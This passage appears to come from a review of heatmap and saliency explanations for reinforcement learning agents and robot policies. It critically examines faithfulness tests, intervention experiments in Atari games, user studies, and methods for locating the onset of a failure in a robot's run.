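Tests that avoid removal can have the same bias in another form. Nielsen and colleagues' own test, EvalAttAI, adds a faint copy of the map to the image in small steps and measures how quickly the classifier's accuracy falls. They found that the plain gradient performed best. But the gradient is by definition the direction in which a tiny step changes the output fastest, so the test favours it. For the braking car, a tiny nudge would change the output only through speed, so a map that leaves out the obstacle would pass the test.

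### One action or a whole run

Almost all of these tests measure a single output. A robot can change its next movement a great deal and still complete the task, or change it slightly and miss the bowl ten steps later. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the common alternative for agents, perturbing the features or time steps that an explanation marks as critical and measuring how far performance falls. Perturbing the uncritical ones serves as a control and should make little difference.

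Kim and Park applied this to OpenVLA-OFT, a policy trained on demonstrations, in their 30 simulated tasks. They ranked blocks, each one input channel in one phase of a task, then replaced the top one to five and reran the whole task. In the table, a higher deletion score means the robot lost more of its success, and a higher insertion score means it regained more when only the top blocks were intact.

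| Ranking of the blocks | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of task success | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Fall in success when one block is replaced | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The immediate change in the action identifies important blocks much better than chance, but it misses some that matter for success. In the deletion test, Shapley values had no clear advantage over replacing one block at a time, so most of the gain probably comes from measuring success rather than the immediate change in the action. The low insertion scores are unsurprising, since most tasks had 16 to 24 blocks and a robot with at most five of them rarely succeeds.

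This comparison has the same weakness as the one Huber and colleagues made with black squares. Kim and Park computed the Shapley values by replacing blocks with average inputs and recording success, and the test uses the same procedure, which puts a ranking based on immediate actions at a disadvantage. The comparison is still fair if the user wants to explain success, but it would be stronger if the test used a different replacement. The method also takes a lot of computation, since 128 orderings of 20 blocks require 2,688 complete runs for one task and one type of replacement.

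*Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) studies continuous control in legged robots, using policies trained to copy reference motions. The policies receive a description of the motion from two encoders. To remove one encoder's information, the researchers shuffled its output among 1,000 parallel simulations at every control step, so each robot received real values from another robot's motion. They used a graded outcome, the error in the joint positions over 10,000 steps.

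On a humanoid, shuffling the wavelet encoder's output left the error at 0.204 radians, while shuffling the other encoder's output raised it to 0.223, as high as shuffling both. On a four-legged robot, the wavelet encoder mattered more. When the researchers gave that encoder more detailed information, the four-legged robot's tracking improved substantially. This supports the shuffling result with separate evidence, although better information might also have helped a policy that had relied less on that encoder.

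Tests that measure outcomes, such as return, suit maps that explain outcomes rather than actions. In the driving example, deleting the first road sign would change the car's turn but not its return. A test based on return would therefore reject a map that highlights the sign, even if the map perfectly explained the turn.

Success is also a poor measure for explaining failures. Kim and Park began with runs in which the robot succeeded, so that removing an input could make it fail. When a run fails with every input intact, removing inputs can't lower its success rate, so a deletion test needs a finer measure, such as the gripper's distance from the bowl at each step.

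## What people conclude from heatmaps, and whether it is right

Deletion and randomisation tests check whether a heatmap matches what the policy computes. They do not check the conclusions people draw from it, and those conclusions can be false even when the heatmap is faithful.

### From a bright region to a strategy

Suppose a faithful heatmap of the grasping arm is bright around the black bowl. A viewer might reason in three steps:

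1. The region around the bowl is bright.
2. So the policy uses the bowl.
3. So the policy locates the bowl and steers the gripper towards it, wherever it is.

The first statement means only that changing those pixels in the way the method does would change the target. The second refers to the bowl instead of the pixels, but those pixels also show the bowl's shadow, a dark edge and a certain spot on the table. A policy that only checked whether that spot was dark could produce the same map.

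The third step can be wrong even if the policy does use the bowl. The arm may follow a memorised path, with the sight of the bowl affecting only when the gripper closes. A heatmap also describes a single moment, while "wherever it is" is a claim about other scenes, for which nobody has made a heatmap.

Dark regions invite the opposite mistake. The Pong agent whose map left out the ball may have been tracking it from memory.

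Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for such claims, which makes them easier to test:

$$\{\text{concepts } X\} \text{ are salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\} \text{, resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}.$$

For the arm, $X$ is the bowl, $R$ is the bowl's position and $B$ is the gripper going to that position. An engineer can test the claim by moving the bowl. If the gripper still goes to the old position, the claim is false.

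### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey and colleagues also surveyed how researchers had used heatmaps of reinforcement learning agents. Of 90 papers, 11 used heatmaps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and together these 11 made 46 claims.

| Type of heatmap | Claims | Claims that explain the behaviour | Claims tested by experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
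| Masking whole objects | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention weights | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **46** | **40 (87%)** | **3 (7%)** |

All 46 claims treat a bright area as the agent's focus, and many go much further. For example, Yang and colleagues made a heatmap in 2018 for the racing game Enduro, in which a bright area moves from the cars to the countdown display when the agent has almost reached its target. They wrote that the agent "celebrates" in advance.

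The percentages depend a lot on that paper. The appendix quotes every claim, and 17 of the 46 are from Yang and colleagues, who tested none of them. Without those 17, 3 of the remaining 29 claims, or 10%, would have been tested. If we count papers instead of claims, 2 of the 11 included a test.

The three tests were simple. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet next to the route, and the agent went straight past it. They also inverted the formation of ships in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had not learned to surface for oxygen, so they watched it play several more games, and it mostly died of suffocation.

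Atrey and colleagues argue that some claims cannot be tested, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent notices a diver but mistakes it for an enemy. Nobody can observe a misunderstanding, but this claim could be made testable. If the agent mistakes the diver for an enemy, replacing the diver with an enemy should leave its actions unchanged.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey and colleagues altered the game itself rather than the images it had drawn. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. Their agents learned Breakout and Amidar with the reinforcement learning algorithm A2C. For each altered state, they drew three kinds of heatmap and measured an object's brightness as the heatmap's average score in a box around the object.

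A good intervention of this kind changes the state but preserves the property the claim is about. For example, mirroring the wall in Breakout moves a tunnel without removing it. The risk is changing that property by accident, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. With the robot arm, moving the hand to test whether the bowl's position matters would also change the distance between the hand and the bowl.

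**Tunnels in Breakout.** The first claim, one of the best known about game-playing agents, was that the agent has learned to recognise a half-finished tunnel and aim the ball at it. The tunnel was bright on the heatmap. If the claim were true, the brightness should have followed the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. But the tunnel became dimmer when they shifted it left and brighter when they shifted it right. The paddle was on the right, so they tried again with the ball and paddle moved to the far left, and the brightness still did not follow the tunnel.

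This is good evidence against the claim that the agent recognises tunnels wherever they appear. It does not show whether the agent aims at a tunnel in the usual place, because the test measured how bright the bricks were in the heatmap, not where the ball went. Counting how often the ball entered a shifted tunnel would have tested the behaviour directly.

In heatmaps of an agent playing Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the score display was often as bright as the player's character, which suggested that the agent was using the score to guide its route. The game is deterministic, so an agent could use the score to track how far along a memorised route it is.

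Atrey and colleagues manipulated the score display in four ways: they froze it, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, or replaced it with a random number at similar intervals. They ran 50 samples and recorded the first 1,000 time steps. The reward changed in every case, usually because the agent died early, and the resets and random numbers did the most harm. The heatmap's brightness over the display hardly changed.

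The experiment supports the second step of the inference, since an agent that ignored the display would have played as before. The third step fails because the maps don't show how the agent was using the score. They looked much the same whether the altered score ruined the agent's game or did little damage.

The change in brightness correlated only weakly with the change in reward, with coefficients of 0.041 to 0.274 for the object-masking maps. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but three of the four have p-values below 0.001 in the appendix table. Those p-values seem to treat about 1,000 consecutive time steps as independent, which they are not.

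**Enemies in Amidar.** Enemies seemed to get brighter on the heatmaps as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues measured distance and brightness over 1,000 frames and concluded that the two were unrelated. They then moved the enemies closer and further away, and the enemies' brightness on the object-masking maps hardly changed.

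In the appendix, the maps made by blurring showed all five enemies somewhat brighter at close range, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. Someone watching those maps would have seen a real pattern, so "unrelated" is too strong. But when the researchers moved the enemies, the pattern reappeared for only one of the five, and weakly, so distance probably didn't cause it.

### The verdict: exploratory

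Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory one. A map can suggest what the agent is doing, but researchers then need an experiment to check. Annasamy and Sycara used their maps this way when they added the pellet.

Three case studies can't show how often such stories are wrong. The researchers picked hypotheses that looked atypical, interesting or popular, in two games, so the failures are not a random sample of the 46 claims. They do show that a plausible story with a matching heatmap can fail its first test, and none of the other 43 claims had been tested by the people who made them.

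Saulières notes that most saliency experiments have used Atari games, so it is also unclear how well the results carry over to robots. Few robotics labs can change a robot's surroundings as freely as researchers can change a game in ToyBox, although simple changes, such as moving a bowl, are easy. Atrey and colleagues also say that repeated interventions would work poorly on agents with a memory.

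### Heatmaps with experiments built in

Beylier and colleagues accept the criticism and try to make the missing experiments part of the method. Besides following each object's total score through training, they compare agents trained under controlled conditions and test the agents' behaviour. Their measure for an object $o$ is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\;\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in o} R^{(k)}_p(x).$$

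Here $X$ is a fixed set of 50 inputs, and $S$ contains the neurons in the last hidden layer that carry at least 90% of the relevance. $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ to the output, and $R^{(k)}_p$ is the part of that neuron's relevance that ends up on pixel $p$. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and half of it traces back to the ball, the neuron adds 0.3 to the ball's score.

A sum over pixels favours large objects, such as a wall of bricks. This bias matters less when comparing agents, because the bricks are equally large for all of them. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) used the earlier version of the measure on Pong, which averaged over an object's relevant pixels instead of summing.

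### Recoloured bricks

Beylier and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games with four reinforcement learning algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN. The last two learn partly from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. In Breakout, all the agents first shifted relevance from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their results improved noticeably. Later, the bricks received about 60% of the relevance in DQN and QR-DQN agents, but only about 20% in A2C and PPO agents.

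This suggests that DQN and QR-DQN agents depend more on the bricks. To test that, the researchers changed the bricks' colour and measured the relative change in reward:

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}.$$

A value of −1 means the agent lost everything. DQN and QR-DQN agents came close to −1 at times during training, while A2C and PPO agents stayed near 0. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. This did not affect any of the algorithms.

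This test is the best evidence in the paper because it used the same agents as the maps, changed the highlighted object, and included a comparison with objects the maps had left dark. A follow-up suggested that replay buffer size was a cause. In DQN agents with small buffers, the bricks received about 25% of the relevance instead of 60%, and these agents coped better with the new colour. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so buffer size is probably not the whole explanation.

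The result supports the claim that some agents depend on how the bricks look. It does not show what they use the bricks for, so it does not test the tunnel explanation either.

### A choice between two balls

The Pong experiment is about what the agent prefers, which goes beyond what it uses. Beylier and colleagues trained A2C agents on three versions of the game: ordinary Pong, one with a second ball that earned nothing, and one where the agent gained a point for hitting the second ball and lost one for missing it.

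Agents gave most relevance to the original ball in the version with the worthless ball, and more to the second ball in the version where both counted. The researchers put 20 agents from each version through 100 trials in which both balls arrived at once, too far apart for the paddle to reach both. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more relevance, and swapping the balls' colours did not change the pattern.

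The relevance scores corresponded to a preference in behaviour, and the reward determined which ball the agents preferred. Agents trained with the worthless ball still gave it some relevance and sometimes hit it. The researchers draw a more ambitious conclusion from this, describing it as misallocated attention and an unintended strategy.

A simpler explanation may be that the agents have trouble telling the balls apart. They see the game in greyscale, where the standard conversion gives the white ball a brightness of 236 and the yellow one about 226, out of 255. They would then need to track both balls, and would sometimes hit the wrong one. Training agents with two clearly different balls would help to decide between these explanations.

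### A simulated arm and moving buttons

The last case study used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. A PPO policy controls the arm using camera images and proprioception, the body's signals about joint angles and forces. In one task, a screen shows a colour and the arm must press the matching one of four buttons. In the other, the arm uses a joystick to park a remote-controlled car.

In the parking task, relevance moved from proprioception to vision as the agents progressed from reaching for the joystick to parking the car, but in the button task proprioception kept the larger share. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were and hardly needed to look at them. They trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres at random, and the buttons received significantly more relevance in these agents ($p = 0.009$).

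This evidence is weaker than it seems. The agents trained with moving buttons had barely learned the task, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the others. The extra relevance that the heatmaps assign to the buttons might be typical of agents that are still bad at the task. The experiment also provides little evidence about how the original agents would behave if the buttons moved. A direct test would be to move the buttons without retraining those agents and see whether they reach for the old positions.

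The main Atari and Pong results also held with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring. For the arm, the paper reports replicating the result only with gradients. These versions measure effects on the last hidden layer rather than on the action. In the A2C and PPO agents, the actor and the critic share that layer, so an object could score highly because it affects the critic's estimate of future reward.

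### Spotting an agent that cheats

Researchers over-interpreting heatmaps is one problem. Whether the maps help other people is a separate matter, and studies measure it in ways that are easy to confuse. Someone who can predict an agent knows what it will do next. Someone who judges it correctly can tell a sound policy from a flawed one. Trust is only a feeling of confidence, and an attractive map of a bad policy could produce that just as well. (ReShap's human study tested whether people could follow a decision tree, and BaTCAVe's survey whether they could guess what a network had learned, so neither measured the effect of a heatmap.)

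Greydanus and colleagues tested how people judge agents from heatmaps. They trained agents to imitate a strong Atari player and added a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen. For one group, the hints encoded the player's most likely action, so the agents could copy it without using the rest of the screen. For the control group, the hints were random. Both groups played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

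Thirty-one students watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without heatmaps and then with them, and were asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. With the maps, 67.7% of participants also recognised that the cheating agent relied mainly on the hint pixels. The maps plausibly caused the improvement, but the study had no group that watched the videos twice without maps, and it used only one pair of agents.

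It is also an unusually easy case for a heatmap. The hint pixels play no part in Breakout, so a viewer who sees them highlighted needs only the second step of the inference to know that something is wrong. Heatmaps may help less when a bad policy relies on the right objects in the wrong way, as when the gripper closes too early on the bowl.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested both description and prediction. They recruited 124 people with no AI training and built a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, an agent trained by reinforcement learning had to attack one of four objects on the map.

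The agent had learned a separate estimate of future reward for each of six reward types, such as damage to enemies or to friendly forts, and chose the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

This lets researchers draw each action's value as a set of bars, one per reward type. One group of participants saw these bars, one saw heatmaps, one saw both and one saw neither. The researchers introduced the heatmaps as being "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which encourages people to read intentions into the heatmaps.

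At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw neither ($p = 0.005$). Across all groups, the reward bars had a significant effect ($p = 0.012$), but the heatmaps did not ($p = 0.086$).

The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent, which predicted heavy penalties for attacking friendly units even in many cases where it was attacking an enemy. All eight participants who noticed this had seen the bars. There is only weak evidence that heatmaps helped in a similar way. Of the fifteen people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen heatmaps, compared with the roughly half expected by chance.

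Participants did less well at predicting the agent, so being able to describe an agent well evidently doesn't guarantee being able to predict it. They had to predict each attack before seeing the explanation for it, so the test measured what they had learned from earlier explanations. No group improved over the session. At three decision points, the people with both explanations predicted worst and those with neither predicted best. Some people in the group with both complained of too much information, and that group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

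### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

A heatmap explains a single moment, so which moments people see may matter a great deal. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) varied both the heatmaps and the moments shown. Some of them also worked on the Atari benchmark in the previous section. They trained three Pac-Man agents using DQN with different rewards. One earned the normal score, one earned points only for power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

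The 133 participants, recruited online, watched short video summaries of each agent. Half saw randomly chosen moments from its games. The other half saw important ones, where importance is the gap between the agent's best and second-best action:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \operatorname*{second\text{-}highest}_a\, Q(s,a).$$

A large gap means the choice matters a lot to the agent's expected return. Within each half, some participants also saw heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation. All participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for relevant objects and losing points for irrelevant ones. They also chose which of two agents should play for them, with a small bonus for choosing the stronger one.

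| Summary | Object score, no heatmaps | Object score, heatmaps | Better agent chosen, no heatmaps | Better agent chosen, heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 0.73 | 54% | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 2.55 | 70% | 71% |

Showing people important moments rather than random ones helped in both tasks, although the difference in the second task was not significant among people who also had heatmaps. Heatmaps brought no significant improvement anywhere. Their effect came closest to significance when people compared agents from random moments ($p = 0.062$) and when they described strategies in their own words after seeing important moments ($p = 0.088$).

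The drop in the object score from 1.50 to 0.73 deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. The researchers tested only whether heatmaps improved the score, and got $p = 0.965$. If the test was one-sided, as it appears to be, the same data would give a p-value of about 0.035 for the claim that heatmaps lowered the score. Nobody had predicted a drop, so it could be a coincidence, but a heatmap of an unimportant moment may well distract people from what the agent is trying to do.

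The second task tested participants' judgement, although Huber and colleagues call it a measure of "appropriate trust". Participants earned the bonus by identifying the stronger agent and never had to say how much they trusted it. Huber and colleagues did ask how satisfied people were with the explanations, and heatmaps made no significant difference to satisfaction either. Most people in the groups that had heatmaps didn't mention them when they justified their answers.

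These results influenced *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), which kept the summaries but replaced the heatmaps with reward decomposition, the method Anderson and colleagues used for their reward bars.

### Glowing furniture in virtual reality

*Immersive Explainability* (De Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025) put 24 people into virtual reality, where a wheeled robot drove towards a goal past five obstacles. The robot's policy was trained with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. The policy received 15 distance readings from a laser scanner and the position of the goal, and it set the robot's forward and turning speeds.

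The explanation was the plain gradient of the forward speed with respect to each distance reading. The software took the absolute values, rescaled the scores so that the largest was always 1, and gave each obstacle a glowing outline whose thickness matched its score. After three seconds the robot stopped, and participants ranked the five obstacles by how important each was to the robot. Each person did this in 48 scenes, with or without the glow and with or without visible laser beams.

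The researchers compared the rankings with the "true" order using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relationship. The average $\tau$ was 0.42 without the glow and 0.52 with it ($p < 0.001$). Five obstacles form ten pairs, so if there are no ties, people ordered about 7.1 pairs correctly on average without the glow and 7.6 with it.

De Heuvel and colleagues see this as better objective understanding of the robot's decisions. But the "true" order came from the same gradients that produced the glow, so participants were reading an answer off the screen, and the experiment measured how well they read it. Considering that, an improvement of half a pair is small. (Ties and outlines of similar thickness may have held the score down.)

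The glow itself could be misleading. An obstacle that made the robot turn without slowing down would hardly glow, because the scores covered only forward speed. Since the largest score was always 1, the display could look just as dramatic when no obstacle had much effect.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well they could perceive, understand and predict the robot. The average was 4.6 with neither display, 5.5 with the glow, 5.5 with the laser beams and 5.6 with both. The beams raised people's confidence as much as the glow did, although they had no significant effect on the rankings. No one had to predict where the robot would go next, so the study shows only that people felt better able to predict it.

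Neither display significantly changed participants' answers to a question about trust. A change would have been hard to interpret anyway, because all participants saw the same policy. To test whether explanations lead people to trust the right policies, a study would need to include at least one policy that deserves less trust than another.

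## Reading heatmaps along a failed run

People often turn to heatmaps after a robot fails, and a single failed run produces dozens or hundreds of them. The mistake may have happened long before the failure became visible, so the heatmap from the moment of visible failure, though the obvious one to open, may come too late to show it.

### Failure onset

Suppose the grasping arm turns slightly too far left at step 25, keeps descending, and closes on empty air at step 40. A heatmap for step 40 might highlight the arm's height above the table. That could accurately explain why the gripper closed, since the policy may close it whenever the hand is low enough. The heatmap can't reveal the bad turn, though, because the input at step 40 includes the arm's position but not how the arm got there.

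Failure onset is the step at which a run goes wrong. To measure it, let $p_t$ be the probability that the policy still completes the task from the state at step $t$. One workable definition of the onset is

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : p_u < \tfrac{1}{2}p_0 \text{ for all } u > t\,\},$$

the first step after which the chance of success stays below half its starting value. With invented numbers for the arm:

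| Step | What an observer sees | Chance of success from here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arm at rest | 0.90 |
| 25 | Arm about to turn | 0.85 |
| 26 | Arm slightly too far left | 0.30 |
| 40 | Gripper about to close beside the bowl | 0.05 |
| 50 | Empty gripper rises | 0 |

The onset is step 25, fifteen steps before the gripper closes and even longer before most people would notice a problem. The factor of one half is arbitrary, but the choice hardly matters here because the chance drops suddenly. If an arm drifts off course a millimetre at a time, a different factor gives a different onset.

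In a simulator, an engineer can estimate $p_t$ by restoring the saved state and running the policy from there, for example 100 times. Testing all 50 steps this way takes 5,000 runs. If the chance of success drops only once, the engineer can instead test the middle step, keep the half that contains the drop, and repeat, which takes about 600 runs. The runs need some randomness, such as sensor noise, because a fully deterministic simulator would repeat the same failure every time. $p_0$ would then already be zero, leaving no drop to find.

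The estimate is also specific to one policy. A better policy might recover easily from the position at step 26, so a low $p_{26}$ does not mean that the bowl was out of reach.

### Comparing a failed run with successful ones

Once the onset is roughly known, heatmaps can help to explain it. A sensible procedure has five steps:

1. Align the failed run with several successful runs of the same task.
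2. Choose one target and use it for every run.
3. Compute the attributions at each step and find where the failed run first departs from the successful ones.
4. Write down a hypothesis about the input responsible.
5. Restore the state just before the onset, change that input, and run the policy again.

Runs should be aligned by events, such as the hand passing a certain height, because one arm may reach the bowl at step 30 and another at step 38. Comparing them step by step would mix different phases of the task, and Kim and Park found that the most important input channel usually changes between phases.

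Heatmaps being compared between runs should explain the same output, but the chosen action may differ between runs. If one arm turns left and the other goes straight, heatmaps for their chosen actions explain different outputs. The sideways motor command is a better target because both runs have one. For policies trained with a critic, the critic's estimate of future reward is another option, though it may be least reliable in the unfamiliar states where failures tend to happen.

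The comparison for the sideways command might look like this, again with invented numbers. It gives a mean and a standard deviation for the successful runs.

| Step | Bowl, successful runs | Bowl, failed run | Reflection, successful runs | Reflection, failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 ± 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.05 ± 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 25 | 0.55 ± 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.04 ± 0.04 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.40 ± 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 ± 0.05 | 0.02 |

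The runs first diverge at step 25, where most of the bowl's influence shifts to a reflection on the table. The difference at step 30 is less informative because the arm is in a different place by then, so the heatmap would differ even if the policy were working properly.

A grid of 8 features and 50 steps has 400 cells. If the engineer flags every cell outside the range that covers 95% of successful runs, an ordinary run will have about 20 flagged cells. The comparison therefore helps the engineer choose an experiment, and the fifth step tests the explanation. In this case, the engineer could remove the reflection from the scene at step 25 and rerun the policy 100 times. If the success rate returns to about 85%, and removing some other bright patch does not have the same effect, the reflection is a good explanation of the failure.

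Published robot studies usually carry out only part of this procedure. For example, BaTCAVe tracked a concept score during a run in which a car steered back towards the road, but based its interpretation on that run alone, without a matched comparison.

### A drone that never turned left

An early robotics example is *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (2018), in which Luo, Green and colleagues trained a simulated drone to collect cubes by flying left, forward or right. They used REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more probable if they came before a reward.

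They compared three policies using Grad-CAM maps for the probability of an action. One policy collected nearly all the cubes, one had trained too briefly to learn anything, and one flew only forward and right, ignoring cubes on the left. When the good policy turned right, the nearest cube was brightest, followed by the next one. The broken policy's maps had roughly inverted colours, with the horizon brighter than anything else, and a cube on the left produced no reaction in the "left" map.

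Luo and colleagues call the inversion odd, but it may partly come from the method. The three action probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. If the probability of "left" stays near zero, the gradient for "forward" is almost exactly the negative of the gradient for "right". Grad-CAM keeps only positive contributions, so the maps for these two actions highlight complementary parts of the image. A bright horizon in one map may mean only that the cubes counted towards the other action.

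The diagnosis was that the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, had been too high. The drone had some early success with "right" and "forward", and large updates eliminated "left" before the drone could learn when to use it. Luo and colleagues report that lowering the learning rate was the remedy. (Elsewhere they describe the broken policy as one trained to avoid cubes on the left, so it is unclear whether the flaw was entirely accidental.)

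The heatmaps played a small part in this diagnosis. Counting the drone's actions would have revealed the missing left turns. Another of the paper's displays, which coloured each camera frame by the action taken, did reveal them, because it contained no "left" frames. The learning rate is not an input to the policy, so no heatmap could highlight it. The engineers had to use their knowledge of the algorithm to get from the symptom to the cause. The paper gives no collection rates before and after the fix.

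In one frame, the good policy turned left even though "left" had a low probability, because it draws its actions at random. A heatmap can explain why the probability was low, but not why the policy happened to draw "left". If a failure begins with an unlikely draw, the image may not explain it.

### What successful runs look like

An engineer needs to know what a normal heatmap looks like to recognise an abnormal one. Kim and Choi provide some of that background by following relevance scores through successful runs of four arm policies, three in simulation and one on a real Baxter robot. The policies were trained with guided policy search and received a camera image, joint positions and joint velocities.

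Kim and Choi first had to adapt relevance propagation to motors. Suppose a neuron with activity 1 feeds one motor through a weight of 2 and another through a weight of −2. The torques are 2 and −2, and the same amounts of relevance return to the neuron. They add up to zero, although the neuron drives both motors. Kim and Choi flip the signs of the weights into any motor with a negative torque, so the neuron receives 2 + 2 = 4. This prevents the cancellation but removes the direction of the effect, so a bright region in the heatmap may push a joint either way.

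Negative inputs need a similar repair, since a joint angle can be below zero. An equivalent way to write the rule for the input layer is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(0,\, x_i w_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\, x_k w_{kj})}\,R_j.$$

An angle of −0.5 with a weight of −2 raises the neuron's input by 1, so the angle gets a share of the relevance. The unmodified rule keeps only positive weights and would have given the angle none.

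The table shows roughly how relevance is divided, averaged over each run, and some highlighted places that seem unrelated to the task.

| Task | Image | Joint and hand readings | Highlighted but apparently irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, simulated | 20% | 80% | Top middle and bottom right of the image |
| Peg insertion, simulated | 60% | 40% | A spot on top of the desk |
| Door opening, simulated | 30% | 70% | Several spots, brighter than the relevant ones |
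| Reaching, real robot | 35% | 65% | Top right and bottom of the image |

All four policies completed their tasks, including the door-opening arm, whose heatmap had bright irrelevant spots. If the arm had missed the handle, those spots would have seemed the obvious cause, but they are just as bright when it succeeds, so they are not enough to explain a failure.

Relevance also shifted similarly in all four tasks. The image's relevance started high and fell, velocity's fell too, and position's rose steeply. Kim and Choi convincingly explain the change in the image's relevance. At the start, the joint positions don't indicate where the target is, so the policy needs the camera to choose a path. Guided policy search trains the network to follow one of a few typical paths, and once the arm is on one of them, its position is enough to continue.

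When the target was moved in the middle of a run, the relevance of position dropped suddenly and recovered several steps later, while the relevance of image and velocity rose. One might look for this pattern when an arm has to correct its course.

The conclusions about velocity are less secure. Kim and Choi infer that velocity controls large movements and position controls fine ones. But the formula multiplies each input by its weight, so a smaller reading tends to receive less relevance. An arm slows down near its target and may speed up when the target jumps, so velocity's relevance could rise and fall with the arm's speed even if the policy used velocity in the same way throughout. Agreement between their three methods does not rule out this explanation, because two of them scale relevance with the input by design, and Kim and Choi multiplied the third method's scores by the input as well.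 Fixing the velocity readings at different moments and measuring the change in torque would be a better test.

### Octo in an unfamiliar simulator

Robots often fail when they move to a new setting. In *Beyond performance*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025) tested Octo, an open robot policy trained by imitation on recordings of real robots, in a simulated industrial environment. Its performance dropped significantly even though the tasks and camera views had changed little. They used a modified Grad-CAM to examine what Octo responded to, and concluded that the policy had trouble generalising to the new images and connecting the instruction to the scene.

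A heatmap is suited to finding that kind of problem. If the instruction names a red block and the map stays on a blue one, the policy may not have linked the word to the object. But the map could look the same if Octo had identified the red block and was steering around the blue one. Changing the instruction while keeping the image fixed would help separate these explanations. Moving from real to simulated images changes textures, lighting and shadows together, so finding out which caused the drop would require changing them one at a time.

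### Measuring reliance on the background

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, tried to turn this kind of inspection into a number. Their Interventional Significance Score blurs random sets of image patches and measures how far the policy's action moves:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-q)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(1-m_i^{(k)}\big)\,\big\lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^* \big\rVert^2.$$

Here $a^*$ is the action for the original image, $\hat a^{(k)}$ is the action under mask $k$, and $m_i^{(k)}$ is 1 if mask $k$ keeps patch $i$ and 0 if the mask blurs it. The probability of keeping a patch is $q$. A patch scores highly if the action tends to change a lot when that patch is among those blurred.

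The simulator then labels each part of the image as robot, task-relevant object or support, or nuisance, such as a wall or a shadow. The Nuisance Mass Ratio is the share of the highest-scoring patches that fall in the nuisance area. If 8 of the 20 highest-scoring patches show the wall, the ratio is 0.4.

The policy was π0.5, fine-tuned by imitation on 3,600 simulated demonstrations of 18 tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested it on those tasks and 23 new ones, with 25 attempts per task for each of five random seeds. It succeeded in 59% of attempts at the training tasks and 24% of attempts at the new ones. Across tasks, the ratio and the success rate had a correlation of −0.77, so the policy tended to fail more often on tasks where the background had more influence.

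That is a strong correlation, but there are several reasons to be careful with it.

- The 205 data points come from only 41 tasks, each counted once per seed.
- The researchers tried five cutoffs for "highest-scoring" and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation.
- The ratio depends on how much of the image is background. If a map were pure noise, its ratio would be about equal to the nuisance share of the picture. Tasks with small objects have more background and may also be harder, which could produce a negative correlation without any reliance on the background.

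The correlation also compares tasks, whereas someone investigating a failure needs to compare runs of the same task. The paper opens with an illustration in which failed attempts at stacking cups depend more on background and shadows than successful ones do, but the correlation doesn't test this difference. Computing the ratio for successful and failed attempts at each task, up to the failure onset, would test it.

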